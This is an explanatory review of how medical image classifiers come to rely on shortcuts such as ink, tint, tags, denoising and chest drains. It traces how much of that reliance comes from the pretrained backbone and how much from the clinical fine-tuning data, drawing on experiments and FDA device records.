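To test the effect of colour directly, the team shifted the tint of 20,260 dermatoscope images and reran the classifiers. Scanoma scored pinker images as more malignant, while DeepDerm, one of the research models, scored them as more benign. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. In *More than skin deep* (2024), the Allen School's account of the work, DeGrave attributes the pinkness to lighting or colour balance. If so, the same mole could get a different score under different lighting. Su-In Lee, who co-led the project, adds that saliency maps are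 poorly suited to finding such cues.

The classifiers' opposite responses to pink suggest that each learned what the tint meant from its own clinical images. A pretrained backbone might make colour easy to detect, but it would not determine whether pink counted for or against cancer. This evidence is only indirect, because the classifiers also had different architectures. The makers of the two apps have not published their training methods, so the apps' starting weights are unknown.

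Some items on the dermatologists' list may not be shortcuts. Hair and skin grooves can indicate where on the body a lesion is, and grooves can also reflect age or sun exposure. But DeGrave and colleagues call reliance on colour balance almost certainly undesirable. Their method can miss cues that rarely appear in the images, such as the coloured patches discussed in the previous section.

All of this evidence comes from researchers' experiments, not from recalls or incident reports. Clinics would have trouble spotting such errors in routine use, because a false alarm caused by ink looks like any other and the surgeon was probably going to remove the marked mole anyway.

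### Foundation models in emergency departments

Products built on foundation models are now reaching hospitals, but much less testing of this kind has been published for them. In January 2026 Aidoc, a medical AI company, announced that the FDA had cleared its triage tool for CT scans of the abdomen. The tool checks scans for 14 urgent conditions, 11 of them newly cleared, so that radiologists can read the most serious cases sooner. It runs on CARE, Aidoc's own foundation model. Aidoc (2026) reports that in the study the FDA reviewed, the tool had a mean sensitivity of 97% and a mean specificity of 98% for the 11 new conditions. The FDA had already cleared Aidoc's rib fracture tool, which was built on the first version of CARE.

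Figures this high limit how much a crude shortcut could contribute. A tool that relied entirely on one artefact would need it to appear in about 97% of the scans with a condition and only 2% of those without. Hospital routine rarely produces such a consistent pattern, but a test set can if its positive and negative scans come from different places, as the COVID-19 detectors showed. Aidoc did not say in its announcement how it collected the scans.

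A partial shortcut would be harder to detect. Suppose 80% of the positive scans for some condition showed a drain or another trace of treatment, and the tool found all of those cases. It could miss 15% of the untreated cases and still have a sensitivity of 97%. Reporting results separately for patients with and without such traces would show the difference, as it did for chest drains and pneumothorax.

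Aidoc's announcements report no shortcut in either tool, but they do not describe a test designed to find one. In its announcement of the rib fracture tool, Aidoc attributes CARE's potential advantages to "a vast and diverse dataset", but does not identify the sources of the data or say whether training began from existing weights. The company also says its platform continuously monitors performance. Monitoring may catch a shortcut once the shortcut fails and accuracy drops, but not while the artefact still accompanies the disease.

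Building many tools on one model also means that a single fault can affect them all. If the shared backbone responds strongly to an artefact, every tool built on it could rely on that response. With separate models, a fault in one would not necessarily affect the rest.

### Gaps in the public record

By mid-2025, the United States had authorised more than 1,000 AI devices. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* and found that the most common use was quantitative image analysis. In July 2025 the FDA added 211 devices to its public list, all cleared since late September 2024. Carey (2025) reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that about 81% of them were radiology products.

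The list is of limited use for tracing a shortcut to its source. The FDA compiles it mainly by searching devices' public summaries for AI-related terms and by looking for AI-related classifications, so it can miss products whose documents do not mention AI. The agency also publishes only a small part of what companies submit. In the July update, it said it would explore ways to identify and tag devices that contain foundation models. Without such tags, the list does not show which products share a backbone or which ones started from ImageNet.

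Developers' papers and announcements supply only some of the missing information. The main text of the papers on Moleanalyzer pro and the chest X-ray product Chest-CAD omits the starting weights. Aidoc's announcements omit the architecture of CARE and the size of its training set. If researchers discovered that a popular pretrained network reacts to surgical clips, a hospital would have no reliable way to find out which of its products to check.

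## How can a shortcut learned in pretraining survive fine-tuning?

A shortcut can survive fine-tuning if the target images never contain the cue, because the network then makes no cue-related errors for training to correct. If the cue appears equally often in both classes, fine-tuning tends to weaken the network's reliance on it, and can remove that reliance when all the network's weights can change. Researchers have demonstrated both outcomes, mostly with everyday photographs.

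### What one training step can change

Salman and colleagues explain the mechanism with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training on one image changes the weights by

change in w = −η · (p − y) · x

Here x is the image as a list of numbers, y is its label (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy), p is the predicted probability of disease and η is a small constant that sets the step size. Since p − y is a single number, the change in the weights is a multiple of the image. If an input is zero in that image, its weight stays the same, however wrong the prediction is.

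Over a whole training run, the total change to the model's weights is a sum of multiples of the target images. The set of all such sums is the span of the images. Training therefore cannot change the model's response to a pattern at right angles to the span, meaning one that overlaps with none of the images.

Suppose a model has three inputs. The first is always 1, and its weight is the bias. The second is 1 if the image shows a lesion, and the third is 1 if there is a tag in the corner. Tags went with positive labels in the source data, so the source model has a tag weight of 3. None of the target images has a tag. The records list the disease for 27% of the target images without a visible lesion and 88% of those with one. Training matches these rates with a bias of −1 and a lesion weight of 3:

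σ(−1) = 0.27 and σ(−1 + 3) = 0.88, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The tag input was zero in every target image, so fine-tuning left the tag weight at 3. A healthy patient's untagged image scores 0.27. If a clinic adds a tag, the score rises to σ(−1 + 3) = 0.88, the same as for an untagged image with a lesion. A test set from the same source would not reveal the problem, because it has no tags either.

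Suppose instead that half of the target images in each class have tags, placed at random. A tagged image without a lesion starts with a score of 0.88, but only 27% of these images have a positive label, so the average error, p − y, is +0.61. Tagged images with a lesion start with a score of σ(5) = 0.99, and 88% have a positive label, so their average error is +0.11. Both errors are positive, so the tag weight falls. The bias and lesion weight also shift at first, but errors on the untagged images push them back. Training settles at a bias of −1, a lesion weight of 3 and a tag weight of 0, where the average error is zero for every combination of lesion and tag.

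Real images have far more inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and 1,000 target images can span at most 1,000 directions among them. Fine-tuning on those images can therefore leave many patterns untouched, but a real cue rarely lies completely outside the span. If a shoulder sometimes brightens the corner of an X-ray, training will change part of the model's response to a bright tag in that corner.

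Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, including unused ones, but the effect can be tiny. With the settings Salman and colleagues used for an experiment on cats and dogs, described below, weight decay shrinks unused weights by less than 0.1% over the whole run.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, state the argument as a theorem. When the target images don't span the whole input space, and the loss has a minimum, gradient descent ends at

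final weights = (a part fixed by the target data) + (the part of the starting weights at right angles to the target images)

In the example, this is (−1, 3, 0) + (0, 0, 3). The second part can also be useful. For instance, if all the target photographs were taken by day, a pretrained network may still be able to recognise objects at night. The theorem applies equally to such a skill and to a shortcut.

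### Adding a backbone

Developers usually discard the source model's final layer, which would remove the tag weight of 3. The reliance can survive only if it is in the backbone. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed a network with two linear layers, a backbone and a final layer, and showed that full fine-tuning leaves the backbone's response unchanged for any direction outside the span of the target images (*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, 2022). The new final layer then multiplies that response by whatever weight it has learned for other reasons.

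Suppose the backbone has a single feature that responds equally to lesions and tags, perhaps because both are bright marks. The final layer gives this feature a weight v. In frozen-feature transfer on untagged images, v has to reach 3 to fit the lesions. Tags then also get a weight of 3, even though the final layer is new and no target image contained a tag.

Under full fine-tuning, the backbone's response to lesions can grow too, so v doesn't have to rise as far. If the steps are very small and v starts at zero, v ends at about 1.6 and the response to lesions at about 1.9, which multiply to 3. The response to tags stays at 1, so the tags' total weight is only about 1.6.

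When tags are added at random, a frozen feature that mixes lesions with tags still cannot separate them, and the best compromise is a weight of about 1.5 for both. In contrast, full fine-tuning can reduce the backbone's response to tags to zero while keeping its response to lesions.

| What can change | Tags in the target images | Lesion weight | Tag weight | Score of a healthy patient's tagged image |
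|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | None | 3 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Whole network | None | 3 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| Final layer only | Half of each class | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| Whole network | Half of each class | 3 | 0 | 0.27 |

With a frozen backbone, the random tags also make some scores less accurate. An untagged image with a lesion now scores 0.59 when it should score 0.88. The error may be smaller with a real backbone, which has hundreds of features that a final layer can combine to cancel some of the response to tags.

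### Yellow squares, people and tennis balls

Salman and colleagues found much the same pattern in real networks. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, left the labels unchanged, and pretrained a ResNet-18, a small standard network, on the result. They then adapted it to other collections of photographs that contained no squares. To measure how much the network still relied on the square, they added it to test images the network had classified correctly and counted how many it now got wrong. For comparison, they did the same with networks pretrained on unmodified ImageNet, since a square can also cause errors by covering part of an object.

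When the pretrained features were frozen, the square consistently caused more errors in networks pretrained on photographs marked with it than in networks pretrained without it. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Marking even a small fraction of the photographs was enough to produce the effect, and marking more did not reliably increase it. Developers therefore can't assume that a rare cue in the pretraining data is harmless.

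The team next placed squares at random across all classes of the target data. Some reliance on the squares remained with a frozen backbone, but it disappeared with full fine-tuning, as in the last row of the table. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, every other architecture they tried relied less on the planted cue than ResNet-18 did under full fine-tuning. The frozen-backbone result was the same for all of them.

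Ordinary pretraining data doesn't contain planted yellow squares, so Salman and colleagues also tested cues that occur naturally. They selected pretraining photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, so that dogs appeared with people and cats appeared without them. After fine-tuning on 970 new photographs of cats and dogs without people, the network's predictions still depended heavily on whether a person was present. This happened with both frozen-feature transfer and full fine-tuning.

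Their experiment on faces is harder to reconcile with the linear example. They pretrained networks to classify celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset as young or old. In the source data, 80% of the young faces were women and 80% of the old faces were men. They then fine-tuned the networks on 10,000 other faces, with 2,500 for each combination of age and gender. Gender varied in this target data but did not predict age, so the linear model would eventually have stopped using it. The networks pretrained on the skewed data remained more sensitive to gender than networks pretrained on balanced faces, even under full fine-tuning.

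One possible reason is that training ended too soon. The span argument covers only what training cannot change, and everything else may not change in a run of only about 200 steps. Gender is also spread across the whole face and mixed up with signs of age, so it is probably harder to isolate than a yellow square.

Finally, the team tested ordinary ImageNet pretraining with no added bias. They laid two patterns over CIFAR-10 test images: the yellow circle mentioned earlier, which ImageNet networks link to tennis balls, and a criss-cross pattern, which those networks link to chain-link fences. CIFAR-10 has no category for either object, but the predictions of the ImageNet-pretrained networks still shifted strongly towards particular categories, again with both methods of adaptation. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were not affected.

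This is the best evidence for inherited reliance because it includes a comparison with training from scratch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so even a large target dataset is evidently not enough to remove that reliance if the cue is missing from it.

### When the fine-tuning data wins

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. They trained one network to recognise gender in CelebA, which gave it strongly gendered features. They trained three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces instead. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each network on 1,024 images to detect one of 11 other attributes, such as earrings. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the false-positive rate, the share of people without the attribute whom the network labels as having it.

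After fine-tuning, the gendered network was more biased than the most biased control for four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). Pretraining mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when it was harder to detect than gender. Both effects were statistically significant, but they came from only 22 observations and had wide margins of error.

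The difference between the gendered and control networks also depended on the number of fine-tuning images. It vanished at around 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. A network trained from scratch was less biased than either network on small datasets, but also less accurate.

More data did not always help. In a test on COCO photographs chosen so that the objects in them were strongly linked to gender, increasing the number of images from 1,000 to 10,000 widened the gap between a gendered network and a control. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that this link was so useful for the task that further training reinforced it.

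Changing the mix of fine-tuning images was more effective. In one experiment, 20% of the people with bags under their eyes were women. A network pretrained with MoCo, a self-supervised method, had an AUC of 0.88, but its false-positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising the share of women to 30% in only the training data cut the gap to 27 points and left the AUC at 0.88. Raising it to 40% cut the gap to 5 points but lowered the AUC to 0.85.

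These changes require extra images of the rarer combinations. If none are available, developers can give the existing ones more weight in training. Weighting them to imitate the 30% mix lowered the gap from 45 to 34 points, with almost no loss of accuracy. This helps less than adding new images, probably because repeating the same few faces adds less variety.

Most of these experiments concern inherited sensitivity, because gender was correlated with the attribute in the fine-tuning data. Theoretical work suggests why this happens. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) analyses a simplified network in which each input has its own pair of weights. Fine-tuning this network favours solutions that reuse inherited features. The mathematical penalty that describes this preference applies to new features but not to inherited ones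 that keep pointing in the same direction.

The backbone described earlier has a feature for letters but none for hazy lung tissue, so a solution based on the letters would be easier to learn. With enough varied data, that solution no longer fits, because the haze explains cases that the letters cannot.

The strength of this preference depends on the network's starting weights. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of simplified network and found a trade-off between relying on pretraining and learning new features. Networks whose earlier layers had relatively small weights before pretraining could do both. The relative size of the starting weights also affected larger networks trained on photographs. Two backbones trained on the same images could therefore differ in how readily they stop using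 an old cue.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Wang and Russakovsky always retrained the whole network, whereas Salman and colleagues froze the backbone in many of their experiments. Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference in results to this freezing. It explains why the reliance on randomly placed yellow squares survived only when the backbone was frozen, but not why the reliance on tennis balls or people with dogs also survived full fine-tuning.

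A better explanation is whether the cue appeared in the target data. Wang and Russakovsky's fine-tuning images included both men and women, so training could correct a false association with gender. CIFAR-10 had no comparable examples to correct an association with tennis balls, and more pictures of trucks and frogs would not have helped. The figure of 4,096 images therefore applies to one attribute in a dataset that contained the cue, and is not a general threshold beyond which inherited shortcuts disappear.

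The two teams also used different comparisons. Wang and Russakovsky counted an attribute as affected only if the gendered network was more biased than the worst of three controls. Salman and colleagues compared each biased network with one pretrained on clean data or trained from scratch, which makes a small effect easier to detect. Salman and colleagues also mainly used ResNet-18, the architecture most vulnerable to the planted square under full fine-tuning, while Wang and Russakovsky used the larger ResNet-50.

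The experiment on young and old faces remains a real conflict, because both men and women appeared in the target data and all the weights could change. The difference between the source tasks may explain it. Salman and colleagues pretrained their network to judge age from biased examples, so its features for age probably included gender from the start. Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned to recognise gender itself, and fine-tuning could add a separate detector for earrings. Nobody has tested this explanation by swapping the source tasks.

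Later studies also show weaker transfer when the target data contain the relevant cue. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, measured social biases, such as gender and skin-tone bias, in 29 versions of CLIP. They then adapted each version to caption images and answer questions about them, using data with many pictures of people. Across 28 comparisons, a model's bias before adaptation was not consistently linked to its bias afterward.

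Ramos and colleagues found that the models' internal representations became more alike during this training, whatever their starting point. They attribute this to the adaptation method, which fits each CLIP model to a language model that stays fixed. A classifier with a new final layer has no such fixed target, so the result may not apply to most clinical models.

Pretraining can even reduce a bias slightly. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) examined how much networks rely on where things are in an image. Networks that started from ImageNet weights inherited some of this reliance, but slightly less than networks trained from scratch learned from the target data.

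### When pretraining helps

If a bias comes from the target data, a better backbone is unlikely to fix it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a coloured tint to ImageNet photographs so that the tint predicted the category in training but not in testing. Pretrained networks did almost no better on the test than networks trained from scratch that were equally accurate on the original kind of image. The pretrained networks did much better than the others when the change at test time was new, such as photographs turned upside down.

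Their theorem predicts that the target data determine how the model treats the kinds of image they contain, and that pretraining determines how it treats other kinds. In a clinical setting, pretraining might help a network handle images from an unfamiliar scanner.

The team also tested fine-tuning on a small, carefully built dataset. In CelebA, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so networks use gender to predict hair colour. The researchers edited the hair in photographs of women to make pairs that differed in little else. A CLIP model fine-tuned on 64 of these images did better on its weakest group, relative to its overall accuracy, than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA. It could also judge men's hair colour, although the 64 images included no men, because it had gained that ability in pretraining.

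Full fine-tuning is better than frozen-feature transfer at removing an inherited shortcut, but it can also damage useful features. Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on ten datasets, each with an additional test set that differed in some way from the training images. Full fine-tuning had an average accuracy of 85% on familiar images, against 83% with frozen features, but only 59% on unfamiliar images, against 66% with frozen features. Full fine-tuning changes the features much more for the kinds of image in the target data than for other kinds, so the final layer no longer fits the other kinds. Training the final layer first and then the whole network reduced the damage and gave the best average accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

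Deep networks can lose much more. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) took a CLIP model pretrained on two billion captioned web images and fine-tuned it on photographs of cars. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 66.6% to 6.8%, although nothing in the car data contradicted what the model had learned about other objects. The accuracy of a similar model pretrained on 100 million images fell only from 52.5% to 43.9%.

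This result shows a limit of the linear argument. In a linear model, each direction has its own weight, so training on cars wouldn't change the response to dogs. In a deep network, the same weights help to process cars, dogs and tags, so fine-tuning can disrupt responses to things that are absent from the target images, and it could disrupt an inherited shortcut in the same way. Salman and colleagues' work with CIFAR-10 shows that some shortcuts survive fine-tuning, but the linear model can't predict which ones.

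The training settings also make a large difference. In another of Hwang and colleagues' tests, standard fine-tuning reduced the accuracy of a network pretrained on the two billion images by an average of 38.1 percentage points on datasets outside the fine-tuning data. With a different optimiser and a learning rate 100 times smaller, the drop was 4.8 points. Gentle fine-tuning preserves more of what the network learned in pretraining, presumably including its shortcuts.

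When a model learns a shortcut may also affect whether the shortcut survives. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained language models on general text, then on music and finally on chemistry. Some models also saw a little of the music text during the first stage. After the music stage, all the models performed about equally well on music, but those with early exposure forgot less of it during the chemistry stage. If the same holds for shortcuts in images, one learned in pretraining could outlast one learned later, even if both looked equally strong before further training. This is only a possibility, because the study measured useful knowledge, not shortcuts.

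Salman and colleagues studied everyday photographs, as did Wang and Russakovsky, so their source and target images had a lot in common. X-rays look much less like ImageNet images, which could make inherited features less relevant or could leave more of them unchanged. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) provides some early evidence of persistence. After full fine-tuning, one component of an ImageNet network still focused on corner text in 98.4% of the affected chest X-rays. However, disabling that component in other X-ray classifiers had no measurable effect specific to such images.

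## How much of the reliance comes from the backbone, and how much from the clinical data?

No single percentage describes the split between the backbone and the clinical data. A false correlation in the clinical data can cause severe reliance on an artefact even in a network that starts from random weights. Changing the backbone has made almost no difference for some artefacts and removed about two thirds of the damage for another. These effects reflect both sensitivity inherited from the backbone and learning from the clinical data, and no study has yet isolated the inherited reliance in a clinical model.

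### Varying the backbone and the correlation

To separate the two causes, researchers have to keep the clinical images fixed while varying the backbone and the strength of the link between artefact and label. A reversed-correlation test then measures how much each network relies on the artefact. Juodelyte and colleagues ran the most complete experiment of this kind on medical images, comparing networks that started from ImageNet, RadImageNet and random weights on three tasks.

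| Task | Images for training and validation | Test images | Share with the finding | Cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung mass on chest X-rays | 248 | 83 | 30% | Tag, denoising, noise |
| Lung mass on CT | 500 | 1,710 | 50% | Tag, denoising, noise |
| Atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) on chest X-rays | 400 | 400 | 50% | Patient gender |

The tag was small lettering, placed far enough from the edge that random shifts and rotations during training would not cut it off. Denoising removed the finest detail from an image, as some manufacturers' software does to make scans easier to read. The noise imitated the grain of a low-dose scan. The team kept both changes too faint for people to see. For the fourth cue, they selected patients so that being female correlated with atelectasis, using gender as a stand-in for anatomical differences in general.

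They added the artefact to 0%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images and to no negative ones. On ordinary test images, a network that relied only on the artefact would have an AUC of 0.55 at 10%, 0.75 at 50% and 1 at 100%. In the reversed test, every negative image had the artefact and no positive image did, so the same network would have an AUC of 0. A network that didn't use the artefact would have the same AUC on both tests.

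### Tags, denoising, noise and gender

On ordinary test images, the ImageNet and RadImageNet networks had similar AUCs, and both improved as the artefact became more common. A hospital that tested them in the usual way would have seen no reason to prefer either. The reversed test separated them. On CT, the AUCs at the 0% and 100% steps were:

| Cue | ImageNet | RadImageNet | Share of ImageNet's fall that RadImageNet avoided |
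|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.84 to 0.02 | 0.84 to 0.22 | 24% |
| Denoising | 0.70 to 0.01 | 0.83 to 0.60 | 67% |

Both networks ranked most healthy slices above most diseased ones with the tag, but only the ImageNet network did so with denoising. The RadImageNet network still ranked diseased slices above healthy ones more often than not, even though denoising had perfectly predicted the label throughout its training.

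The ImageNet networks also lost more performance on chest X-rays when the cue was a tag, denoising or gender. The gap was smaller for gender than for the artificial cues. It averaged 0.12 across the steps from 10% upwards and was statistically significant at each one. The gender result may be more realistic, because every tag looked alike, whereas women's chests look different from patient to patient.

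Noise did not fit this pattern. Both networks relied on it heavily and to a similar extent on X-rays, while the RadImageNet network was more robust on CT. Noise appears as independent specks on an X-ray and as connected streaks on a CT scan. RadImageNet contains CT scans but no X-rays, so Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that its backbone had never learned to disregard the specks. A medical backbone may therefore offer little protection on a type of image that was missing from its pretraining. When the team used high versus low noise as the cue, instead of noise versus no noise, both networks relied on it less, presumably because it was harder to detect.

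These results all concern inherited sensitivity, since the clinical data contained the false link. Results were similar across four architectures, all convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. But the datasets were tiny. Only about 25 of the 83 X-rays in the lung mass test showed a mass, so an AUC from that set could easily be off by 0.1.

### Why two thirds is not a general share

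The 67% for denoising comes from comparing the two falls:

(0.69 − 0.23) / 0.69 = 0.67

The split between the backbone and the clinical data depends on the artefact and the type of image. The same calculation puts the backbone's share of the reliance at two thirds in this case and 24% for the tag, and would put it near zero for noise on X-rays.

The backbone's share also depends on what ImageNet is compared with. In the CT experiments, networks that started from random weights deteriorated about as much as those that started from ImageNet. Using their fall in the calculation instead of RadImageNet's reduces the backbone's share from two thirds to roughly nothing. Both figures are correct. The first is for switching from ImageNet to RadImageNet, which would have prevented much of the damage from denoising, and the second is for dropping pretraining altogether, which would have prevented hardly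 any. In this case, it is more accurate to say that RadImageNet protected the network than that ImageNet harmed it.

The reliance cannot be divided into one share from the backbone and another from the clinical data. Removing the artefact from the training images would have avoided the whole fall, since the fall is measured from the step at which no training image contained the artefact. Changing the backbone would have avoided 67% of the same fall. These figures add up to 167% because the damage depends on both the false link and the backbone's sensitivity to it, so reducing either one reduces the damage. Wang and Russakovsky found something similar with photographs, where modest changes to the fine-tuning data made up for a biased backbone.

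The scale also distorts the comparison. An AUC cannot go below 0, and ImageNet's final scores of 0.02 and 0.01 are almost at that limit. Two networks could both score 0.01 even if one relied on the artefact much more than the other.

The experiment leaves open whether RadImageNet protects against shortcuts because it is medical. It also differs from ImageNet in colour, number of categories and variety of images, as Juodelyte notes in her doctoral thesis, *From Cats to CTs* (2024). The RadImageNet networks also trained for longer, averaging 141 passes through the data against 72 for ImageNet. A related study, *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* (2024), addressed part of this problem by editing the pretraining images. Removing fine detail from ImageNet made the resulting network about as robust as one pretrained on the original RadImageNet,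 while emphasising fine detail in RadImageNet made its network rely on the shortcut. Because the clinical data and the architecture stayed the same, this is strong evidence that networks inherit sensitivity to the shortcut from pretraining. It also suggests that the content of the pretraining images matters more than whether they are medical.

ImageNet pretraining can even protect against shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes networks trained to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which the animal's colour matched the label. A randomly initialised network relied mostly on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied mostly on the animal. ImageNet includes cats and dogs, so the pretrained network started with good features for telling them apart. That advantage may not extend to lung masses, for which ImageNet has no category.

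### Is a random start a fair comparison?

A random start can be a misleading baseline on small datasets, even though it contains nothing from pretraining. In the X-ray experiments on lung masses, the randomly started networks tended to call every image negative because they had learned too little about the task to pick up either the disease or the shortcut. Their score therefore stayed steady as the artefact became more common, which could be mistaken for robustness. The CT data had equal numbers of positive and negative images, which prevented this problem and exposed the reliance on the shortcut.

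Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) made a fairer comparison in *Transfusion*. They trained several networks from ImageNet weights and from random weights on two medical collections, each with around 200,000 images. One contained retinal photographs, which doctors use to diagnose eye damage from diabetes, and the other, CheXpert, contained chest X-rays.

On the retina images, ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.967 with ImageNet weights and 0.964 without them. Much smaller networks did almost as well and gained nothing from pretraining. On the X-rays, pretraining helped with some findings and slightly hurt with others. With only 5,000 retina images, ImageNet weights raised ResNet-50's AUC from 0.922 to 0.946, but a smaller network improved only from 0.936 to 0.939. Much of the benefit on small datasets may therefore come from making an oversized network easier to train.

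With 200,000 images, a network trained from a random start can be as accurate as a pretrained one, so a difference between them in a reversed-correlation test would not be because one was worse at the task. Juodelyte and colleagues, however, had at most 500 images. Transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and learns how to combine them, may need pretraining more. In *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation* (2025), transformers trained from scratch did consistently worse on medical images than fine-tuned ones.

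Raghu and colleagues also examined which pretrained features survived training on the medical images by comparing each layer's responses before and after. Pretrained networks stayed noticeably closer to their starting point than randomly initialized ones only in the lowest layers. Large networks changed little in those layers even when they started from random weights, so a feature's survival does not prove that it was useful.

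The study did not test for shortcuts, but it suggests that a backbone could still make an artefact easier to use after its advantage in accuracy has disappeared. The backbone's lowest layers respond to edges and textures, which could help a network detect lettering or grain. Models with equal accuracy can also differ in how much they rely on shortcuts, as those pretrained on ImageNet and RadImageNet did despite similar scores on ordinary test images.

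Some shortcuts may also lead networks to the same mistakes whichever backbone they start from. Juodelyte fine-tuned ImageNet and RadImageNet networks on seven medical datasets and found that their errors overlapped more than independent errors would. Both may have picked up the same misleading cues from the clinical images, which would be local learning, but hard or mislabelled images could produce the same overlap. ImageNet was the more accurate starting point on most of the datasets, so choosing RadImageNet for its robustness may reduce accuracy.

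### Pretraining on an unbiased clinical task

RadImageNet was a ready-made alternative to ImageNet. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, instead built a backbone to resist a particular shortcut. They trained networks to diagnose heart failure from X-rays of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. An attribute such as the patient's age group or sex matched the diagnosis perfectly in the training data but had no connection with it in the test data.

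Their proposed remedy had two stages. They first trained the whole network to recognise pneumonia in data where the attribute did not predict the disease. They then froze the backbone and fitted only the final layer to the biased heart failure data. The first stage was meant to teach the network signs useful for both diseases, such as fluid in the lungs, without encouraging it to develop features for the attribute.

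They also ran a more controlled version with an artificial cue, applying a blurring filter of one strength to images from patients with heart failure and a slightly different strength to the rest. A network trained to tell the two strengths apart had an AUC of 0.98 for an easy pair of filters, 0.85 for a moderate pair and 0.73 for a difficult pair. The table gives the AUC for heart failure when the false link was absent from the test set.

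| Pretraining | Weights adapted to heart failure | Age | Sex | Body mass index | Easy filter | Moderate filter | Difficult filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | All | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| ImageNet, then public chest X-rays | All | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet, then public chest X-rays | Final layer | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
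| The same, then unbiased pneumonia task | Final layer | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The first two rows differ only in pretraining, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the backbone's effect. A network trained on heart failure data without the false link had an AUC of 0.82. With the easy filter, the ImageNet network's AUC was 0.29 lower and the chest X-ray network's was 0.23 lower, so pretraining on chest X-rays avoided about a fifth of the drop. With the moderate filter, it avoided about two fifths. Some of this gain may be unrelated to shortcuts, since a backbone pretrained on many chest X-rays should be better at diagnosing heart failure.

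Freezing the backbone helped further in most columns, and so did the pneumonia task. Together, the three changes avoided a little over half of the loss with the easy filter and about three quarters with the moderate one. The differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain because the test set for the patient attributes had only 111 patients. The improvement from the first row to the last was statistically significant for every attribute, but not for the moderate or difficult filter.

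The remedy reduced the shortcut but didn't remove it. When sex was the false cue, it could be predicted from the ImageNet network's heart failure scores with an AUC of 0.92. After the full remedy, the AUC was still 0.84. The public X-rays may have contributed, because their labels had their own correlations. For example, almost all of the labelled findings were linked to age.

Jabbour and colleagues then biased the pneumonia task too, varying the correlation between pneumonia and the filter from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, while the heart failure data kept its perfect spurious correlation. Small amounts of bias did little harm. With the easy and moderate filters, a strong correlation in either direction lowered performance almost to the level of the ImageNet network.

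At the negative end, the filter that marked heart failure had marked the absence of pneumonia during pretraining. If the network had carried over its old conclusion, the two biases would have opposed each other. But the clinical model inherited a sensitivity to the filter from the backbone, and its new final layer could give the filter whichever meaning fit the heart failure data.

The experiment also qualifies the earlier finding that freezing preserves inherited shortcuts. Freezing stops a network from forming new features, including detectors for artefacts in the clinical data. This helps if the backbone responds weakly to the artefact and hurts if it responds strongly. As Jabbour and colleagues let more of the network change, performance on the unbiased test generally fell. For some cues it recovered slightly once every layer could change, perhaps because those networks needed longer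 training to learn the shortcut.

### Transformers and real chest drains

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with transformers, varying both the backbone and the strength of the correlation. Two later studies cover parts of it, using X-rays that contained real chest drains.

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, compared eight pretrained transformers, six medical and two general, and trained a ninth, SegFormer, from scratch. The dataset had 4,758 chest X-rays, half with a pneumothorax. Drains appeared in 74% of the positive images and 11% of the negative ones, so a network that detected only drains would have an AUC of about 0.81.

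The team then looked at the smallest pneumothoraces, which are the hardest to see. SegFormer found 91% of them in patients with a drain and 46% in patients without one, a gap of 45 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the gaps for the eight pretrained networks ranged from 24 to 57 points. The two general models had gaps of 34 and 57 points, so they were not consistently worse than the medical ones.

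A network with no pretraining thus fell in the middle of the range, which is good evidence that a network can learn this shortcut from the clinical data alone. It is weaker evidence about how much the backbones contributed, because SegFormer has a different architecture from the others and only 138 of the small pneumothoraces had no drain. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the backbones at a very low learning rate, a thousandth of the final layer's, so the networks may have stayed close to their pretrained state.

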